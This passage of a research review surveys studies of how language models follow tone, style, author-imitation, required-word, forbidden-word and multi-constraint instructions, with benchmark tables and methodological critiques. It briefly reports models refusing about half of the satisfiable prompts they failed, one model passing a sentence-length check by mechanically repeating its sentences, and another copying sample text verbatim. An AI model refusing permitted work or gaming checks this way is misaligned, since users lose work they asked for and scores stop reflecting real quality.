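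*SENSESHIFT* (2026) reports a small experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote positive, negative and neutral story endings, with and without the word "very" in the request. According to an automatic sentiment scorer, "very" made little difference. The endings leaned positive even when the request was for a negative one, and few reached either extreme.

### The right direction but the wrong amount

In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested finer control by asking three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters to write arguments, stories and descriptions at five levels of a style, from none to the maximum. GPT-4.1 then ranked the five versions by comparing them in pairs. For formality and assertiveness, the average rank correlation with the requested order was between 0.66 and 1.00, depending on the model and the task. Control was much less reliable for clarity,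 the closest of the six styles to plain language, with averages from −0.02 to 0.92.

A perfect correlation here shows only that the texts were in the right order. Five texts with formality scores of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 out of 100 would get a correlation of 1, though no reader would notice the difference.

Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, measured the missing part. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write at a requested point on a scale from −1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant), and had a second model score the results on the same scale. Their main measure is the gain:

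gain = change in measured tone / change in requested tone

A model that does exactly as asked has a gain of 1. Requested and measured pleasantness had a correlation of 0.94, but the gain was only 0.26. When the request was for the most pleasant tone possible, the text scored about 0.19. The gain for arousal (how calm or excited a text is) was even lower, at 0.13.

Kim and Khalid blame the training examples, because the model learned by comparing candidate answers and hardly any of them were strongly emotional. Adding more extreme targets and more varied candidates raised the gain for pleasantness to 0.40.

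Some of the shortfall may come from the scorer, though. It was trained on mostly neutral texts, and models trained that way tend to give scores near the middle. A different scoring model gave the same result, but the study used the same training texts throughout, and no human readers checked whether the generated texts felt as mild as their scores suggested.

Asking for more of one quality can also change another. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, had models rewrite texts to be, for example, slightly more formal or much harder to read. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and split the error into two parts:

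miscalibration = error along the requested direction / requested change

side effects = unrequested change / total change

Suppose a user wants formality to rise by 0.4, and the rewritten text is 0.3 more formal but also 0.3 harder to read. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall divided by the 0.4 requested, or 0.25. The total change is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42. The side-effect score is the unrequested 0.3 change in reading difficulty divided by that total, or 0.71.

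Chang and colleagues found a median side-effect score of 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B, so a typical rewrite changed about as much in ways the user hadn't asked for as in the way they had. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but were not much better at avoiding side effects. When asked only for harder text, the model also made it more formal. Requests that went against this tendency, such as harder but less formal text, had an overall error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that went along with it. A request for a formal summary in easy words also goes against this tendency.

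Part of the miscalibration comes from the wording, since "slightly" has no defined amount. But models also miss exact numerical targets. In examples from *GenCtrl* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B was asked to write at a stated percentage of formality. When the target was 25.65%, its text scored 12.27%, then 25.24% after it was told its score. It stayed above 99% when asked for 96.31%, however often it got feedback.

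The evidence suggests that models usually change their writing in the requested direction but often miss the requested level. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which describes a system that corrects reading level in a loop, sums up earlier work on readability in much the same way. Models can undershoot or overshoot the target. Kim and Khalid's model changed its tone too little, while most of the models asked for grade 6 made their answers simpler than that.

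### Writing like a particular person

Some users would rather show a model a few of their own texts than describe their style. Researchers score the model's imitation with authorship analysis tools, which estimate whether two texts have the same author.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this with 400 ordinary writers. A model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in their style. Trained classifiers then compared the result with the real text. These are the shares of GPT-4o's texts that they attributed to the same author:

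| Type of writing | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blogs | 8% | 19% |

The 95% for news is weak evidence of imitation, since GPT-4o got 93% without seeing any of the journalist's work. The two texts shared their content, and news writing is fairly uniform, so a match was likely even without imitation. Samples helped more with emails and blogs, but about four in five blog posts still failed. GPTZero, a program that detects AI-written text, also classed fewer than 0.1% of GPT-4o's news articles as human, even with the samples. It may be especially good at detecting OpenAI's models, since it classed about 20% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's articles as human.

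In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They gave each model three reviews by one person and asked for a new review in a different product category, so that topic would help less. Software converted each text into a list of numbers reflecting its style and measured the distance between lists. An imitation succeeded if the distance was below 0.265, the threshold that best separated pairs by the same author from pairs by different authors. All the chosen reviewers' own texts met this threshold.

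GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded in imitating the target author. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%. GPT 5.2's imitations were at an average distance of 0.449 from the target author's writing, which is greater than the average distance of 0.371 between two reviews by different people.

Gemini 3 Pro did far better, at 32.5%, but mostly by copying from the samples. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched the samples. Gupta and Ishihara found 58 exact matches when they compared the reviewers' own texts with one another. When a more detailed prompt told the models not to copy, Gemini's reviews still had 690 exact matches, and its success rate rose from 29% to 36%.

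## Can models use required words and avoid forbidden ones?

Required and forbidden words are much easier to check than tone or plain language. If a summary of the pay dispute has to include "arbitration" and must not name the chief executive, a program can search the text for both. The program still needs a rule for what counts as a match. Exact matching is strict for required words and lenient for forbidden ones, because a summary that uses only "customers" would fail a requirement to include "customer" but pass a ban on it.

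A common test of required words is CommonGen, a benchmark that gives a model a short list of everyday concepts and asks for a sentence that uses them all. For "dog, frisbee, throw, catch", a model might write "They throw the frisbee and the dogs catch it", and the scorer has to decide whether "dogs" counts as "dog". *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the all-pass rate on this task, which is the share of cases where a model used every word. The rate was 95% for GPT-4 and 91% for GPT-3.5, but only 63% for LLaMA3-8B and 55% for LLaMA2-13B. None of these models is current.

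Longer lists were much harder. When Li and colleagues drew words at random from the whole benchmark, GPT-3.5's all-pass rate fell from 98% with three words to 13% with 15. If GPT-3.5 had been as reliable on each word as it was with three, the extra chances to fail would have lowered the rate only to about 90%. Fifteen unrelated words are also hard to fit into one sensible sentence, even for many people.

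With five required words per sentence, GPT-4 included 92% of ordinary words but only 58% of compounds such as "jellyfish", mostly because it split them in two. Given "courthouse", one model wrote about a basketball court beside a player's house. A checker would catch the missing word, but the sentence had also lost the legal meaning.

Li and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to summarisation. Models had to summarise a table of facts from a Wikipedia biography in a short paragraph, using keywords from the table's headers. These are the all-pass rates:

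| Model | 5 keywords | 10 keywords | 15 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 87% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 80% | 77% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 84% | 45% | 39% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 87% | 21% | 21% |

GPT-3.5 did far better here, with 15 keywords to include in a paragraph, than it did in a single sentence. We can't tell whether the extra room, the keywords' shared subject or the three worked examples in the prompt helped most.

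### Required words in a required place

*Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Chen and Wan, 2023) divides constraints into three types. Lexical constraints require certain words. Structural constraints govern counts and positions, such as requiring "cat" in the second sentence of a story. Relation constraints require two words to have a given grammatical relation, as in "the way it worked", where "worked" belongs to a clause that modifies "way".

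| Constraint | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all the keywords | 97.3% | 94.9% | 84.2% |
| Put one word before another | 92.3% | 91.4% | 51.3% |
| Put a word in a given sentence | 72.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| Link two words by a given relation | 49.5% | 47.0% | 35.5% |

LLaMA2-13B scored 84% on keywords in Chen and Wan's test but only 55% in Li and colleagues' test. Chen and Wan accept inflected forms, so "shaved" counts as "shave", which probably explains part of the gap. Differences in the prompts may explain some of the rest.

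LLaMA2-13B did no better than chance (about 50%) on word order. When models had to put a word in a specific sentence, their errors came mostly from miscounting sentences. When placements one sentence too early or too late also counted as correct, GPT-4's success rate rose to 89.9% and GPT-3.5's to 68.4%.

Chen and Wan then asked the open models whether their own outputs complied, and took high scores as a sign that a model understood the constraint. LLaMA2-13B got an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 90 for keywords and 52 for words in a given sentence. If F1 measures how well the model detects compliant outputs, as is usual, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 91 and 54. The scores therefore give little sign that LLaMA2-13B could recognise its own failures.

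In 2025, newer models still had trouble following instructions about precise positions. *LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,475 English and Chinese instructions, each of which specifies where to look, how to compare, and what to compare with. For example, an instruction could require the last sentence of the second paragraph to contain "strike". Others specify the number of words, letters or punctuation marks, so the benchmark covers more than vocabulary. Its checker agreed with human experts on 97% of 500 cases.

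OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 70.2%, followed by three other OpenAI reasoning models at 65% to 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.9%, Claude Opus 4 37.0% and GPT-4o 27.8%. On the hardest instructions, o3 fell to 49.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 32.3%. Nesting instructions tended to lower scores more than adding instructions did. For example, a rule about a word within a sentence within a paragraph was harder to follow than several simple rules side by side.

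Ren and colleagues attribute OpenAI's lead to reasoning. As in LIFEBench, though, reasoning can't be the only cause. Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, scored 34.6%, about the same as the 34.9% scored by GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering.

The leading models can now easily include required words. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* tested 20 models on business reports that had to contain up to 500 given words, and the best model included 68% of the full list. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), and the newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of a 2,000-word list.

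These rates are per constraint, so a model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits about 50. A model can also lengthen a report to fit in the keywords, which it can't do with a 60-word summary.

### Could the model have avoided the word by luck?

A model can comply with a ban even if it ignores the instruction. Almost any summary of the pay dispute would comply with a ban on "giraffe". IFEval's forbidden-word prompts have this weakness to varying degrees. In one example given by Dong and colleagues, the model must write a rap without the words "Yo", "check" and "peace". Without the ban, a rap might well have included "Yo", but perhaps not the other two. Compliance rates for bans therefore need a baseline too.

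Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, measured one with the party game Taboo, in which a player has to describe a word without using the most obvious clues. They took 194 cards from an Italian edition and asked two open models for descriptions of up to 30 words. The ban covered the forbidden words and any words with the same root. Without the ban, only 25% to 34% of descriptions happened to comply, depending on the model. With it, the rates were as follows:

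| Who wrote the description | Complied |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 72.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 97.4% |
| People, speaking spontaneously | 82.1% |
| People, writing carefully | 97.5% |

The ban clearly worked, and reasoning helped a lot. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned first, it sometimes used related forms of the forbidden words but never the words themselves. Each human figure comes from about 40 descriptions, so the comparison with people is rough. Avoiding forbidden words didn't ensure that a description was useful. People guessed the right word from 23% of the descriptions that models wrote under the ban, compared with 85% of the carefully written human ones, though the two sets used different cards.

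### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, went further and measured how likely each word was before forbidding it. He calls this likelihood semantic pressure:

P₀ = probability that the answer's first word is X when the prompt does not forbid X

For "The capital of France is ___", the pressure on "Paris" is close to 1. The measure adds up the probabilities of "Paris" in different capitalisations and excludes "Parisian".

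Rana used 2,500 prompts that each call for a one-word answer, split equally among idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, common sense, creative prompts and surreal ones. A separate language model answered each prompt without seeing the target word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched the target. He also chose prompts to cover the range of pressure as evenly as possible, but few fell in the middle.

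Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two versions of each prompt, one plain and one with an added instruction not to use the target word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with that instruction, for a total of 40,000.

| Pressure | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
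| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

He then fitted a curve to the individual answers:

violation rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For a word with a pressure of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 0.28 = −2.67, which gives a violation rate of 6.5%. For a pressure of 0.9, the sum is −2.95 + 2.48 = −0.47, which gives 38.6%. Even at a pressure of 1, where the model would always have used the word, the curve predicts a violation only 45% of the time.

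The curve describes averages and predicts the result for any single prompt poorly. Some high-pressure prompts almost never led to a violation, and others nearly always did.

In Rana's figures, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of about 56 percentage points at pressures of 0.8 and above. At pressures below 0.2, the average probability rose slightly, by about one point or less. These averages combine his separate results for prompts where the ban worked and prompts where it failed. So the ban helped most where violations were most common, and a low violation rate for an unlikely word is not evidence that the ban had any effect.

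### What happens inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 successive layers. Rana estimated what the model would have answered if it had stopped after each one. The forbidden word had almost no probability until the last six layers, which was also where the ban either took effect or failed.

Rana compared prompts with the same pressure, counting a prompt as a failure if the model's top answer used the forbidden word. Without the ban, successes and failures looked nearly identical inside the model. With the ban, the word's probability at high pressure fell by 0.90 in successes but by only 0.19 in failures. Some of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because a word has to stay probable to be the top answer.

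In each layer, attention brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, including the words "Do not", and a feed-forward network then processes the result. In the last layer, attention pushed against the forbidden word and the feed-forward network pushed towards it. When the ban failed, the feed-forward network's push was stronger than when the ban worked (12.4 compared with 9.7 on the model's internal scale), and attention's push was weaker (0.8 compared with 1.2).

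Rana tested whether the late layers carry the effect by copying the model's internal state from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time. Copying an early layer changed nothing, but copying the last layer in successful cases raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, partly undoing the ban.

### Does naming a word make the model use it?

A popular explanation for why models mention things they were told to avoid is that they are like people who try not to think of a pink elephant and immediately think of one. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) states a version of this, that including a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even if the prompt forbids it.

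Rana tested for two signs of this effect in both failures and successes. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern is not strong evidence for the effect. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so naming a word does seem to backfire sometimes, mostly when the word was unlikely to begin with.

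In 40% of the failures, the ban lowered the word's probability noticeably but not by enough, and in another 33% it made little difference. Most violations therefore happened because the word was already likely and the ban did too little to reduce its probability.

The copying experiment gives the popular explanation somewhat more support. In failures, copying in the late layers from the run without the ban lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had made the word more likely. However, Rana sampled these cases evenly across the pressure range. Only about a fifth of the failures came from the highest-pressure group, compared with 70% in the full dataset, so the experiment overrepresents lower-pressure cases, where bans tend to backfire.

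Other work points to a limited effect. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a forbidden concept remains detectable inside the model, but less so than one the prompt simply mentions. If bans generally backfired, we would expect the forbidden concept to be more detectable. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) describes a rebound, but it measures word probabilities, not texts the models wrote.

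Rana suggests leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction, for example by writing "do not mention any cities" instead of "do not say Paris". This is plausible when naming the word backfires, but he didn't test it. Negative wording may itself be a problem, since *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* reports that it also lowered compliance with a rule to use a keyword exactly once.

### From one-word answers to summaries

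Rana's study covers one small model and one-word answers, and both limits matter. A model that can't say "Paris" in one word has no good alternative, whereas a summary can replace a chief executive's name with "the company's head". On the other hand, a summary gives the model many more chances to slip, and the name may appear throughout the source text. It would be a mistake to use his curve to predict how often a summary will contain a forbidden name. (Readers may also come across different numbers from the same study, because the first version contained errors and Rana reran every experiment.)

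Larger models do better on longer texts, although the studies handle baselines less carefully. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time and included required ones 98% of the time when given one instruction at a time. In the marketing texts and memos of *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (November 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both avoided forbidden keywords more than 99% of the time, while five open models did so 75% to 91% of the time.

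Many of those forbidden words were hard to avoid, such as "camera" in a text about a smartphone, so the high scores are more impressive than they would be for words unrelated to the topic. But the scoring was lenient, because a text passed if it left out at least half of its forbidden words.

Models may also follow bans better than other constraints when they have more to do. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to follow formatting rules while doing a second task, such as arithmetic. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, but hardly at all for prohibitions.

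No one seems to have published a test of forbidden names in summaries, or repeated Rana's measurements on a leading model of 2026. A good test would first record how often each name appears in summaries written without the ban. It would also need to check for descriptions that identify the person without the name, such as "the former airline boss who took over in March". Avoiding such descriptions is closer to leaving out a whole topic, which models did much less reliably in Kim and Kim's test of unwanted perspectives.

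## What happens when several constraints apply at once?

A summary can cover the union's objections at the right length and still fail because it names the chief executive when the user asked it not to. Users usually need a text to meet every constraint at once, which is much harder for a model than meeting each one separately.

The all-pass rate, the share of texts that meet every constraint, depends on the per-constraint rate and the number of constraints. If a model meets each of k constraints independently with probability p, the expected all-pass rate is p^k. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time would then meet all four constraints in the union request 66% of the time, and a set of eight constraints 43% of the time. To meet all eight in 90% of texts, it would need to meet each one 98.7% of the time.

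The formula assumes that constraints fail independently. If 100 texts have eight constraints each and the per-constraint pass rate is 90%, there are 80 failures in total. The all-pass rate is 20% if those failures fall in 80 different texts, but 90% if they all fall in the same ten. So a user can't tell from a published per-constraint rate how many texts will satisfy every constraint.

### One to ten instructions on the same task

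ManyIFEval, the benchmark in *When Instructions Multiply*, isolates the effect of the number of instructions by using the same 216 writing tasks from IFEval at every level, with one to ten instructions attached. Comparing easy prompts that have one constraint with hard prompts that have five would confuse that effect with the difficulty of the prompts. There are 15 types of instruction, such as keywords, character counts, bullet points and a ban on commas, and checkers score all of them. The team removed types that conflict or that models almost always fail, so this is a fairly easy test. The middle three columns are all-pass rates.

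| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 10 | Per-constraint rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 71% | 39% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 63% | 19% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 40% | 2% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 32% | 2% | 72% |

The first six models score almost the same with one instruction, but their scores range from 78% to 2% with ten. IFEval, which has at most three instructions per prompt, shows little of this spread, with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B all scoring between 84 and 86.

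Each instruction became harder to follow when others were present, and the failures then combined much as independent failures would. GPT-4o followed single instructions 94% of the time. If that rate had held for ten instructions given together, with independent failures, it would have followed all ten 54% of the time (0.94 to the tenth power). It actually followed each one only 85% of the time, which predicts an all-pass rate of 20% (0.85 to the tenth power), and the measured rate was 21%. Across six models, multiplying the rates for instructions given alone missed the true all-pass rate at ten by 34 percentage points on average, while multiplying the rates measured with all ten present missed it by two.

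More reasoning helped. o3-mini's all-pass rate at ten instructions was 53% at low effort, 64% at medium and 78% at high. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 38%, twice DeepSeek-V3's rate.

A model judge would have missed most of these failures. When GPT-4o replaced the checkers, the all-pass rate rose from 57% to 82% with five instructions and from 21% to 66% with ten. Judges tend to overlook violations, and a response with only one violation passes if the judge misses it.

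*When Instructions Multiply* found a similar decline when the instructions arrived one turn at a time in a conversation. *ComplexIF* (2026), a newer benchmark of conversations with many constraints, attributes its difficulty to the number of constraints, not the length of the conversation.

### Up to twelve constraints

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on up to twelve constraints. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint and relies only on checkers, which made 369,753 checks. The texts are short essays, not summaries. One prompt asks for an essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

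Many of the constraints are stranger than anything a user is likely to want, such as requiring every word in the text to be different or every sentence to be longer than the last. They are also strict, so a 48-word text fails a request for 50 words. A program discarded contradictory combinations, which made up about a third of those with four constraints and 98% of those with twelve.

Averaged over all the models, the per-constraint rate followed a simple curve:

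per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Vasileva fitted a curve to the measured rates for prompts with one to eight constraints. The curve starts at 72% for one constraint, and each additional constraint multiplies the rate by 0.922. The measured rate was 70.7% at one constraint and 40.7% at eight, where the curve gives 40.8%. The curve also predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints to within 0.2 percentage points. The all-pass rate fell much faster, to 5.7% at eight constraints and 1.4% at twelve.

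The next table gives per-constraint rates for six of the models. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which each model's all-pass rate fell below 50%.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | All-pass below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
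| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 64.6% | 53.8% | 42.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |

 

GPT-5.5 had the highest per-constraint rate at every number of constraints from one to twelve. Across all satisfiable prompts, its all-pass rate was 64.2%, compared with 49.6% for Claude 4.7 Opus in second place. For 12 of the 15 models, the all-pass rate was below 50% by the time prompts had three constraints.

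The ranking below GPT-5.5 is less reliable because Claude 4.7 Opus could write up to 16,384 tokens per response and the others only 4,096. With the smaller limit, Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth. The prompt also told models to put the final text between two markers, and when the markers were missing, the checkers scored the whole response, including any reasoning that had leaked into it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers only 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%. With a larger output limit and no other change, DeepSeek's all-pass rate fell below half at five constraints instead of three. Its 12.1% in the table is therefore a poor measure of how well it writes under constraints.

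Vasileva calls the decline a phase transition and concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints. But a rate that shrinks by a steady proportion has no threshold, and how many constraints a model can reliably follow depends on how hard they are. o3-mini, which is older than any of the GPT models in this test, met all ten of ManyIFEval's easier instructions 78% of the time.

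Models followed some types of constraint much more often than others. Across all levels, they avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time and included required words 80% of the time, but wrote the exact number of sentences only 54% of the time and the exact number of paragraphs 40%. Relative to the initial rate, each added constraint reduced compliance about twice as much for constraints on structure and sentence order as for constraints on words and letters. The score for forbidden words has no baseline, so chance may explain part of it.

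A pass doesn't always mean the text is good, either. One constraint required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote distinct sentences but failed because two of the three pairs that had to match in length differed by one word.

Kutomanov objects more broadly that when all the constraints in a test apply to one text, adding another also makes the writing task harder, because each required word has to fit with all the others. Some of the decline may therefore occur because few good 50-word texts satisfy eight rules at once, so it doesn't show that models lose track of long lists.

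### Are the failures really independent?

The measured all-pass rate was 5.7%, some 70 times higher than it would be if the failures were independent. In that case it would be roughly the product of the single rates, and 0.41 to the eighth power is about 0.08%. Vasileva nonetheless describes the failures as nearly independent.

Averaging over strong and weak models explains part of the gap. If one model met 80% of constraints and another met 2%, they would average 41%. If each constraint were met independently, the first model would meet all eight in 17% of its texts and the second almost never, so their average all-pass rate would be about 8%. The 15 real models differ less than that. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of that figure.

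The rest of the gap suggests that failures tend to occur in the same responses, and results for individual models support this. Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of constraints when it had five at once. If failures were independent, it would have met all five in 33% of responses, but the actual rate was at least 50%. For GPT-5.5 with six constraints, the expected rate was 40% and the actual rate was again at least 50%.

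Failures can cluster because one error can break several constraints. A text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count. A refusal or a page of leaked reasoning can break most of the constraints. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed.

Vasileva's main evidence for independence is that the average correlation between failures on two constraints was only 0.067. But this figure uses the median across models, which plays down any clustering of failures that only some models show. Even small correlations can also have a large combined effect. If every pair among eight constraints had a correlation of 0.067, a writer who meets each constraint 80% of the time would meet all eight about 25% of the time under a beta-binomial model (a standard model of correlated outcomes), compared with 17% if failures were independent.

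Only one of the 601 pairs of constraints had a clearly negative correlation, so there was almost no sign that meeting one constraint generally caused models to break another. There is also little to gain from looking for constraints that work well together. The main way to raise the all-pass rate is to get models to follow each constraint more reliably.

### Plans, corrections and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. The first was an instruction to plan before writing. It made no consistent difference compared with a prompt of the same length without that instruction, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse.

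The second gave the model its own text to check and revise. The all-pass rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but didn't improve for Claude 4.7 Opus.

The third generated five texts and counted a success if any of them met every constraint. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be:

1 − (1 − p)^5

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick were only 22 to 24 points, although nearly all the texts were different. The models evidently kept failing on the same prompts. With five attempts, the models could still handle one or two more constraints, provided that a checker could pick out the successful text.

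### When constraints pull against each other

The constraints in MOSAIC, the benchmark in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (January 2026), are closer to what a company might ask for than Vasileva's, which are mostly mechanical. Seven models wrote marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and staff memos under one to 20 constraints drawn from a list of 21. Code checked the formatting, wording and sentence rules, and GPT-4o-mini judged the rest.

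Compliance varied more by constraint than by model. All seven models scored 99% or more on positive language and clear purpose. Compliance ranged from 42% to 81% for a Flesch Reading Ease score of 70 to 80, which indicates fairly easy prose. Llama-3.3-70B put the body of the text into dashed lists 99% of the time when asked to, compared with 7% for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When there were more than 15 constraints, nearly all the models met a smaller share of them. The study reports this average share but not the all-pass rate, so its results don't show how often a text met every constraint.

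MOSAIC also found that most models were less likely to hit the reading-ease target when they used the required keywords, with a correlation of −0.28 for Llama-3.3-70B and −0.32 for Mixtral-8x7B. This conflict matters for summaries because a plain-language summary that has to include "arbitration", for example, must make up for a four-syllable word elsewhere.

Some of the other reported links are weaker than they look. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between clear purpose and unambiguous language was 0.87, but the model failed each only about once in a thousand texts, so the figure depends on a few failures.

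Two rules in the coding test in *When Instructions Multiply* appear to conflict. One limits lines to 79 characters, and another requires a licence notice, which the models may have written in long lines. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to the line limit in 99% of programs when it was the only style rule, but in 20% when five other rules applied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%.

Sometimes no text can satisfy every constraint in a request. Vasileva included 444 such prompts. For example, a prompt might ban the letter "e" but require the word "telephone". When a letter ban conflicted with required words, models included the words 73% to 100% of the time and obeyed the ban at most 7% of the time.

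### Does the order of the constraints matter?

In MOSAIC, the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on later ones. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found that position had almost no effect. The correlation between position and success averaged 0.029 in absolute value, and its sign changed from one level to the next.

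Part of the disagreement comes from how MOSAIC measures position. Its score for position 1 covers lists of every length, but its score for position 20 covers only lists of 20. If long lists are harder, early positions will look better even if order has no effect. This could explain some of the advantage for early constraints, though not the opposite pattern in Claude and Gemini. Those two models' scores also spiked at position 19 and dropped sharply at position 20, where the score depends on only about 200 texts per model.

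Vasileva compared positions only among prompts with the same number of constraints, which avoids this problem. But the analysis pooled 15 models, so a preference for early constraints in some could cancel out a preference for late ones in others. The two studies are therefore compatible if models have modest biases in different directions.

*Order Matters* (2025) tested whether models do better when hard constraints come before easy ones. Overall, they did, and Vasileva cites differences of up to 25% from that work. A correlation with position alone wouldn't detect this effect, because a constraint in third place can be harder or easier than its neighbours. However, compliance with content constraints and with required openings or endings tended to fall as the order moved towards hardest first. Anyone who sends the same list of constraints thousands of times could easily test a few orders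 on the model they use.

### Summaries with several targets

Studies of summaries measure distance from a target instead of pass or fail. They mostly use MACSum, a dataset of human summaries that Zhang and colleagues built around length, extractiveness, specificity, topic and speaker. People didn't always find it easy to meet several of these targets at once either, and annotators could skip combinations they found too difficult, though they rarely did. In the news part of the test data, summaries with "high" specificity scored 4.82 on the dataset's measure of detail and those with "normal" specificity 4.67, so the two labels hardly differed in practice.

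Models can struggle to meet even one numerical target at a time. In *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models* (2024), large models such as GPT-4o and Llama3-70B kept to a topic well but missed their length and extractiveness targets about half the time, despite repeated feedback.

Ryu and colleagues therefore developed PACO (September 2025), which adjusts one attribute at a time and searches for a good order. The model first writes a summary that aims at all the targets. PACO then asks for a revision that fixes only one attribute, such as length, measures the result, and decides which attribute to adjust next. It explores several sequences of up to five revisions using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that spends more effort on the sequences that have worked best so far. In the end it keeps the best-scoring summary from any point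 in the search:

score = 1 / (average error + ε) + (average topic and speaker match) / 10

The errors are the distances from the targets for length, extractiveness and specificity, and ε again prevents division by zero. The targets came from the human summaries. These are the average errors on MACSum's meeting transcripts, with length in words and the other two apparently in percentage points:

| Model and method | Length | Extractiveness | Specificity |
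|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, one request | 55.7 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PACO | 18.0 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one request | 15.7 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, model makes its own plan | 24.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, repeated requests for everything | 11.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
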